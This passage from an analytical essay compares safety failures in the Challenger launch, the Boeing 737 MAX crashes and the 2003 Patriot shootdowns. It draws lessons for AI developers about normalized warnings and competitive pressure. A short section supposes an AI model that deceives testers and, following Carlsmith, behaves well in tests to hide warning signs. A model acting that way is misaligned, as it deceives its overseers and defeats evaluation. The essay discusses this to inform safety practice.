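Another explanation is that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Mulloy's remark about April and the way Mason spoke to Lund support this. So does the timing of the 1983 waiver, which two NASA officials said was approved so that the next shuttle could fly, although the official who signed it denied any connection.

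But as a deliberate gamble, the launch would have been a very bad one. Postponing would have caused NASA some delay and embarrassment, while an explosion could kill the crew and ground every shuttle. NASA had also called off the launch on January 27 because of high crosswinds, when the schedule was just as tight. It seems to have treated the cold differently because it had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that officials would not have launched if they had had the 53°F limit in front of them.

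Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice is also evidence that he, at least, was not knowingly gambling. He and Mulloy both argued that the second ring would seal if gas got past the first. The argument was poor, because in 1982 Marshall had stopped classifying the second ring as a reliable backup, but they seem to have believed it.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken the rules to meet the schedule. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, came out on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules had led them, one reasonable-looking step at a time, to accept a fatal fault. She called this process the normalization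 of deviance. For the O-rings it went roughly as follows:

1. Something happened that the design didn't allow for. Gas burned a ring.
2. Engineers investigated, found a plausible cause and estimated how bad the damage could get.
3. Managers reviewed the estimate and formally accepted the risk.
4. The next flight landed safely, which seemed to confirm the estimate. Damage of that size now counted as normal.
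5. Worse damage appeared. People compared it with recent flights instead of the original design, which allowed no damage at all, and the process began again.

This process can happen without anyone deciding to gamble. It also explains how a margin as thin as the one from 1984 could seem reassuring, when a ring might lose 0.090 inches and had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. With a proper safety margin, the expected loss would have been zero, leaving the full 0.095 inches to spare.

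The fourth step is the weak point. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared it to Russian roulette, because surviving one round doesn't make the next any safer. A safe landing is some evidence of safety, but not much. If every launch had a 4 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, 24 launches in a row would still succeed about 38 percent of the time. The earlier successes were also weak evidence about a launch 25 degrees colder than any of them.

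### Suspecting and knowing

Normalization makes it hard to say whether people knew about the danger. Mulloy knew that gas had burned the rings and that losing a joint could kill the crew. But he had also taken part in reviews that classified the damage as acceptable, so he could know all of this without believing that the next launch was especially dangerous. Reviewers resolved the concern on paper before each flight, although nobody had fixed the joint.

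According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. On the legal scale from intent to accident, "had known" suggests recklessness and "should have known" suggests negligence. Which applies to people who have normalized a danger may depend on whether recklessness requires only knowing the facts or also drawing the obvious conclusion from them. Willful blindness, deliberately avoiding confirmation of a suspicion, doesn't fit well either, because NASA and Thiokol kept investigating the rings.

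The engineers had also partly come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, meaning temperatures the shuttle had already experienced. He objected when the forecast fell outside that range. This supports Vaughan's account, because even the strongest critic of the launch had accepted damage that the original design ruled out.

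### Objections to Vaughan

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than it fits the night before it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was a matter of power. In his reading, the engineers had not come to see this launch as normal, and managers overruled them.

A good deal of testimony supports Perrow. The engineers opposed the launch, and the managers left them out of the final decision. Lund admitted that Thiokol had reversed its usual standard of proof, which is hard to describe as following a routine. But the managers who overruled the engineers could cite years of official reviews, and without those it would have been much harder to dismiss a warning about the crew's lives. Normalization may have given the managers an argument for launching, which their authority allowed them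 to act on.

Not everyone followed the rules, either. Mulloy said NASA's procedures didn't require him to tell Aldrich about the dispute, because it was a matter for his level of management and Thiokol had settled it. Aldrich replied that the rules required managers to report critical problems to him. The Commission found that NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and that Marshall hadn't done so.

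The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed with much of the Commission's report but disagreed about the underlying problem. The Commission had emphasized poor communication and a flawed process, and thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House committee said that every level of management had received information about the faulty joint, and that headquarters had been given a detailed briefing in August 1985. It thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who planned a 27-month repair program and kept flying in the meantime.

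Both explanations can be right, because they explain different things. A phone call to Aldrich might well have saved this crew, but NASA would probably have launched with the same joint on a warmer day and could have lost another crew later. The Commission thought the August briefing was detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight, which supports the House committee. The House committee's explanation also seems more useful for prevention, since better communication wouldn't help much if the people receiving the warning had already learned to accept the fault.

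The two investigations also attributed the pressure to different sources. The Commission, in a passage reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, traced "a relentless pressure" for more flights to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launch vehicle. The House committee admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure. It also found that NASA's contracts rewarded low cost and punctuality more than safety. Normalization doesn't rule out pressure as a cause. Grounding the shuttle would have ruined the schedule, so everyone had a reason to prefer an analysis that allowed the next flight, even if nobody thought of flying as a gamble.

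### How far the case applies to AI

AI developers could explain away repeated warnings the same way. Suppose a company catches its model deceiving testers, finds a plausible cause, retrains the model and sees less deception. It releases the model and nothing terrible happens. When the next model deceives testers slightly more often, the company may compare it with the last model instead of asking why it accepts any deception. Like Boisjoly, a safety team that objects after several releases may have to prove that disaster is likely.

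Crews recovered the boosters after almost every flight, and anyone could measure how much rubber the O-rings had lost. NASA misread this evidence, but the evidence was sound. Test results for an AI model may be less reliable because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a power-seeking model has a reason to behave well in tests. Fewer warning signs may only mean that the model is hiding them better. An AI developer therefore has less reason than NASA had to be reassured by a good record, and it may never find evidence as clear as a burned O-ring.

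NASA could also have easily reduced the risk that week by waiting for a day above 53°F, a temperature at which the joint had at least held before. Developers don't know of any comparable limit within which a suspect model is safe, and a rival may release its own model while they look for one.

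## The Boeing 737 MAX and models that trace accidents to competition

Competition played a more direct role in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes than in the Challenger launch. Boeing built the aircraft because a rival airliner was taking its customers. Two of the planes crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

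*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the decisions behind the crashes. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation of Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They had Boeing's internal emails and interviewed some of the people in charge, so the facts are well documented, though the staff interpret them as critics of Boeing and the FAA.

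### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 airliner with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial airplane business, told employees that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on its 737. He preferred to design a new small airplane for the end of the decade.

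That spring, according to the *New York Times*, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus but also committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing had given up the all-new design. One industry analyst estimated that developing a new airplane would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion.

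Airlines would find the updated 737 more attractive if they didn't have to retrain their pilots in simulators. Boeing therefore aimed to design the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after at most 16 hours of training on a computer. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

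### Software that moved the tail

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS brought the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail.

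At first MCAS worked only at high speed and in maneuvers that airliners rarely make, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly force the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

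Several people at Boeing came close to noticing this. In a simulator in November 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorized to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When a similar question came up in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down if the reading was faulty. That same month, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, as later happened on both flights.

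Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS. He later told the committee's staff he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

### What Boeing left out

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". On March 30, 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the stronger version, and the committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about it.

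Boeing recorded the test pilot's slow reaction in at least six internal documents but apparently never told the FAA, because no rule required it to. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing found the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

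The FAA was badly placed to notice any of this. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had also provisionally accepted that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, and it estimated that their computer training could take about two hours.

### The months between the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. A different crew took off the next morning with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea after 13 minutes.

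From then on the MAX was a suspect system, even on a narrow reading of the term, because the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a stabilizer that moves on its own. The draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after some had asked about it. On November 27, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks. They argued that MCAS had a backup, because a trained pilot was "part of the system".

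In December, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life, even with the emergency directive in force. That is about one crash every two years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

The estimate is a weaker reason to ground the MAX than it seems, because the FAA planned to wait only seven months and the fleet was still small. Suppose the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years. A fleet of 400, about the MAX's size by March, would then have roughly a 2.5 percent chance of a fatal crash in seven months. Officials may have thought this risk tolerable for a short time, but the passengers taking it did not know about it.

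The estimate also assumed, generously, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. By December, two crews had encountered the fault in flight. One crashed, and the other survived with a third pilot's help. If one pilot in ten failed to respond properly, the same calculation would give more than 150 crashes over the life of the fleet and about a 22 percent chance of a crash before July. The FAA might have doubted its assumption if Boeing had told it about the test pilot.

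Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, had estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million on each, which comes to about $2 billion in all. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS by reading about it. In February, FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off". On March 10, the Ethiopian flight's left sensor began to give false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

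This part of the case easily passes the but-for test. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December, the people on the Ethiopian flight would not have died, and no other company was ready to fly a dangerous aircraft in its place. The role of competition is less clear. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep delivering aircraft, but the FAA had no rival and earned nothing from sales. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the FAA's failures to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it regulated. In an FAA survey, 49 percent of the employees who responded thought safety concerns would not be addressed. But Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that what the agency had learned about MCAS after Lion Air did not alarm him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Officials who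 believed this could have decided not to ground the MAX without any pressure from Boeing.

### Rasmussen: drifting towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that major accidents often result from competition and cost-cutting rather than a coincidence of unrelated mistakes. In his model, people can choose how to do their work within limits set by cost, workload and safety. If they spend too much, the organization fails financially; if the work is too hard, they can't keep it up; and if they take too many shortcuts, they have an accident. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both move the organization towards an accident. The organization may not notice, because it can see its costs every quarter but may not learn where the safety limit is until an accident happens.

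Much of the MAX's history fits this model. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from testing the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. In 2013 its managers rejected a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training for pilots. People may also have wanted to save effort. Nobody repeated the failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, and delegating certification plans left the FAA's own staff with fewer to review. None of these decisions alone would have destroyed an aircraft.

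But the most important change to MCAS came all at once, when Boeing's managers approved it at a single meeting. The first crash came only 17 months after the design began carrying passengers, with no long series of near misses that could come to seem normal, as the damaged O-rings had at NASA.

Boeing was also not close to financial failure. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, about six times what it saved by updating the 737 instead of designing a new airplane. Its executives had reason to fear losing customers to Airbus, but the company could afford more testing. Some of the pressure came from shareholders who wanted higher returns, rather than from a threat to the company's survival.

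Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new airplane instead of the MAX, and the MAX crashes would not have happened. Competition therefore seems to be a but-for cause of the crashes, but this doesn't prove that Boeing would have built a safer aircraft under less pressure. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 787, which was a new design, in January 2013 after two battery incidents. US investigators found inadequate FAA oversight and faulty safety assumptions at Boeing in that case too.

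### AcciMap: sorting causes by level

Rasmussen also devised the AcciMap, a diagram that sorts the causes of an accident by level, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. Arrows connect each cause to whatever it helped bring about. An AcciMap of the Lion Air crash might look like this as a table:

| Level | What happened | What it helped bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Government | US law let the FAA delegate certification to manufacturers' employees | Boeing staff checked much of Boeing's own work |
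| Regulator | The FAA delegated most of the plans and never had a full picture of MCAS | An FAA official let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual |
| Company management | Boeing answered the A320neo with an updated 737 and promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulators | Avoiding simulator training became a design goal |
| Technical and operational management | Boeing strengthened MCAS, kept it on one sensor and didn't repeat the failure analysis | One false reading could put the aircraft into a dive |
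| People doing the work | A mechanic fitted a faulty sensor, and a captain didn't report the use of the cutout switches | The next crew met the fault unprepared |
| Equipment | The sensor misread the angle, MCAS activated repeatedly and the disagreement alert didn't work | The crash |

The table has no row for competition because Rasmussen treated market pressure as an outside force acting on the levels. Here it acted through Boeing's management, which wanted to match Airbus and so aimed to avoid simulator training for pilots. That goal led Boeing to play down MCAS, so the Lion Air pilots didn't know what was moving the stabilizer on their plane's tail.

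The evidence for these connections is good. Boeing signed a contract that put a price on simulator training, and its employees wrote down why they wanted to play down MCAS. The evidence that competition led Boeing to rely on one sensor is much weaker. An AcciMap uses the same kind of arrow for all of these connections, so it's useful for finding possible causes but not for judging how much each one mattered.

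The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model leads to a similar list. It compares an organization's defenses to slices of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A working alert, a fuller report from the captain or a better check on the repaired sensor might each have saved the Lion Air flight. Reason distinguished the mistakes of pilots and mechanics from "latent" weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident.

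Charles Perrow, who criticized Vaughan's account of Challenger, emphasized technology more than she did. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and people have little time to react. The Lion Air pilots did face a confusing mix of warnings and had little time to sort them out. But the failure itself could have been foreseen, since someone at Boeing had asked about it almost three years earlier.

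### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Pilots and flight computers control an aircraft, managers control its design, and a regulator controls the managers. Each controller needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback, and an accurate picture of whatever it controls. On this account, an accident can happen even if every part works as its designers intended. The 737 MAX had inaccurate pictures at every level:

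- The flight computer had a false value for the angle of attack, and MCAS didn't compare it with the other sensor.
- The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.
- Teal approved a stronger MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.
- The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual knew only about the weaker version.

Some of the people who asked the right questions had no power to change the design, while Teal, who had that power, didn't know the answers. STAMP draws attention to this problem, which a simple chain of causes can miss. A company could have the same problem without any competitors, though a tight schedule leaves less time to correct it.

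STAMP is less helpful for explaining the months between the crashes. By December 2018, the FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft and a fairly accurate picture of what was wrong with MCAS. It overestimated how well pilots would handle a malfunction, which in STAMP can count as another inaccurate picture. But it also decided how much risk passengers should bear while Boeing worked on the fix, and better information alone wouldn't settle that question.

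Leveson's approach also led to STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards before an accident. An analyst lists the actions a controller can take and asks when each would be dangerous. An action might be missing when it's needed, happen when it shouldn't, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario about controlling a possibly untrustworthy AI system and identified causes that less structured methods could miss. According to Mylius, frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks but don't describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

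This analysis covered a scenario, so it can't show how well STAMP would explain a real AI disaster, but the same questions apply to a release decision. In the power company case, the executives approved the model for the grid before the safety team had finished its work, which STPA would class as an action taken too early. An analyst could then ask what made the early approval likely, and an obvious answer would be the rival five weeks behind.

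### Where should an investigator stop?

All these models lead investigators to look for causes further back, but none includes a rule for when to stop. Rasmussen observed in 1990 that people usually stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar explanation, or find something they know how to fix.

People tracing the causes of the MAX crashes have stopped at very different points. After the Lion Air crash, FAA officials concentrated on the pilots, so their immediate remedy was to remind pilots of an existing procedure. The House committee traced the crashes to decisions at Boeing and the FAA. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the chain of causes began when Boeing decided to update a half-century-old design. Some Boeing employees went back to the company's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which they thought finance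 gradually replaced engineering as its priority. One could continue to the airlines that wanted cheaper training and the passengers who buy the cheapest ticket.

The FAA's explanation stops too early, since the Ethiopian crash happened four months after the agency's reminder to pilots. Blaming passengers goes too far back to suggest a remedy. It makes more sense to stop where a particular person or institution could have acted, and where the same action would help prevent other accidents. A rule requiring manufacturers to disclose alarming test results would meet this standard. Preventing Airbus from selling a more efficient airliner would not, because airlines and passengers benefit from that kind of competition.

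Tracing an accident back to competition can also hide the choices individuals made. People at Boeing acted differently under the same competitive pressure, which suggests that competition doesn't explain everything the company did. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the program's general manager about production pressure. Pierson later said he told the manager that the military would stop work over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Forkner, by contrast, told colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training, and wrote of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of it.

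But Forkner didn't choose the goal of avoiding simulator training, and Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for achieving it. Someone who blames Forkner alone stops tracing causes too early, as the FAA did when it blamed the Lion Air pilots. It seems fairer to say that Boeing rewarded this behavior, but he could still have acted differently.

### The second sensor

Boeing's clearest alternative was to connect MCAS to both sensors. The version of MCAS it had already put on the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force, used at least two. That version also moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX already had a second sensor, and after the crashes Boeing decided to have MCAS use both.

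A computer with two sensors can't always identify the faulty one, but it can switch MCAS off when their readings disagree. That would probably have prevented both crashes, since a faulty left sensor triggered MCAS each time.

Boeing's reasons for not doing this are less clear. The emails about cost mostly concern training and manuals. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers had identified false sensor readings as a possible failure but had judged it unnecessary to analyze them in combination with other failures. The engineers seem to have relied on pilots to respond in time. This looks more like a bad engineering assumption than a deliberate attempt to save money, though people in less of a hurry might have questioned it.

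Boeing could have sold a safer version of the same aircraft, perhaps a little later. Firm A's manager in the two-firm race had no such option and could only release a dangerous system or let a dangerous rival take the market. If Boeing had lost orders in the meantime, airlines would have flown more A320neos, which didn't have Boeing's software. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry, but it didn't make restraint pointless.

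### Boeing's and the FAA's defense

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The FAA's review of MCAS, which it drafted between the crashes but never finished, also found no violation. Boeing says it told regulators several times about extending MCAS to lower speeds, and that FAA staff observed the stronger version during test flights. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manuals were meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

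Complying with the rules is a better defense against an accusation of lawbreaking than against the claim that Boeing built an unsafe aircraft. The committee replied that the rules are inadequate if an aircraft can meet them and still crash twice in five months. That moves some of the responsibility from Boeing to whoever wrote the rules. Muilenburg's explanation is harder to accept, because the 2013 minutes record a different reason for playing down MCAS. Still, the committee admitted that it had difficulty telling intentional deception from poor judgment.

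Boeing's defenders can also argue that the pilots contributed to the crashes. An MCAS failure looked like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots already had a procedure, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had used that procedure successfully. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause of the Ethiopian crash but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. According to their preliminary report, the pilots did cut power to the stabilizer but then couldn't move it by hand.

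Better flying might have saved either aircraft, so the pilots' actions may be but-for causes too. But any pilot error is a weak excuse for the design, because Boeing had counted on pilots to recognize a strange failure within seconds, even though its own test pilot had failed to do so.

### What the law decided

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, a much narrower account of the cause than the House committee's. In 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors after the crashes.

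The Justice Department reopened the criminal case in 2024, when it concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and the department later decided not to prosecute. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request but made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

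Boeing had by then accepted liability to the families of those killed in Ethiopia, so juries had to decide only how much it should pay, and not how much the pilots, the FAA or the race with Airbus had contributed to the crash. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* previewed the third such trial in an Illinois federal court. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on the flight, heard Boeing admit 100 percent responsibility in open court in August 2026. The jury awarded the family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

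Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the MAX, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. A later Delaware suit over safety and manufacturing problems failed, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. That suit centered on a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, not on the two crashes.

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes. They accused him of defrauding Boeing's customers by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

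## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a suspect automated system in war

War seems a better excuse than business for using a suspect system, because an army that holds back a weapon during an invasion may lose soldiers, whereas Boeing could have delayed its airliner and lost some sales. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Some of the weaknesses behind the shootdowns had already shown up in exercises.

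A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In Iraq it was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but it could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### How a Tornado became a missile

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, as the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The strike killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*.

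The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply to the encrypted version of this signal, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power, a failure the cockpit might not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the Patriot battery.

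Without a reply, the computer had to rely on the flight path. Its rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. In the inquiry's view, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

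### The second shootdown

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

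Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director had forgotten, or had never known, that they were in automatic mode. Because of the commanders' precaution, the routine order had the effect of an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who was killed as Lieutenant Nathan White.

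### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly.

According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were of little concern at that height, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because the software was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

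In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army was pleased with the system. In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on how people work with automation, concluded that the Army was heading for trouble, and told the people who developed Patriot and its training. They weren't persuaded. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, even though later tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. As with the O-rings on the space shuttle, the close calls seem to have reassured people because nobody had died.

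By 2003 Patriot was therefore a suspect system, but the evidence against it was scattered among exercise results, test reports and an unpublished paper, and it isn't clear that any one commander had seen all of it. Hawley claims only that specialists can foresee the kinds of error that will happen, not when or how often. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team read his paper after the shootdowns and told him it had predicted everything, but a general warning about automation can't have predicted a dead power supply or missing codes.

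Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials write detailed requirements at the start, and most serious testing comes when the design is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to change it. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flawed acquisition and software development, causes well above the level of the crews, contribute to military accidents.

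### What each inquiry blamed

| Inquiry | Causes it named | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | Broad classification rules, weak rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation, missing codes, the Tornado's failed IFF, its route, misleading instructions for aircrew | An IFF check after takeoff, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, better airspace coordination |
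| Defense Science Board | Unreliable IFF, air defense systems that didn't share information, largely automatic operation | Repair IFF, connect the systems, give operators more control |
| US Army board, as Hawley describes it | Training by "rote drills", a tactical director who didn't stop the missile in flight | A reprimand for the tactical director, among others |
| Hawley | Unquestioning trust in automation, thin training, late testing | Treat the system as fallible, train crews on hard cases, test earlier |

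Caplin (2004), a junior British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the "immediate cause", but that no single cause was to blame. Like NASA's investigators, the British inquiry looked for causes it could correct, and the published remedies mostly concern things Britain could change. The inquiry thought the classification rules should have been much narrower, but those rules belonged to the US Army. It could only send its report to the Americans and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

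Comparing the two shootdowns helps narrow the list. A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, according to the British inquiry. It probably wouldn't have saved White, because the battery fired at a missile that didn't exist. Narrower rules for anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have helped White either. Heavy reliance on the system's classification contributed to both shootdowns, which supports Hawley's emphasis on trust and the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control. But these are only two cases, and the board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed.

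The crews had reason to trust Patriot, which shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But by Hawley's count, Patriots engaged only eleven targets, so almost one in five was friendly. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate per flight can produce a large share of mistaken shots. The Defense Science Board thought automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

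Hawley thought the proposed reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The British inquiry also found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement. A rule already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. It would be hard to call such an operator the main cause of a launch.

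### What the war explains

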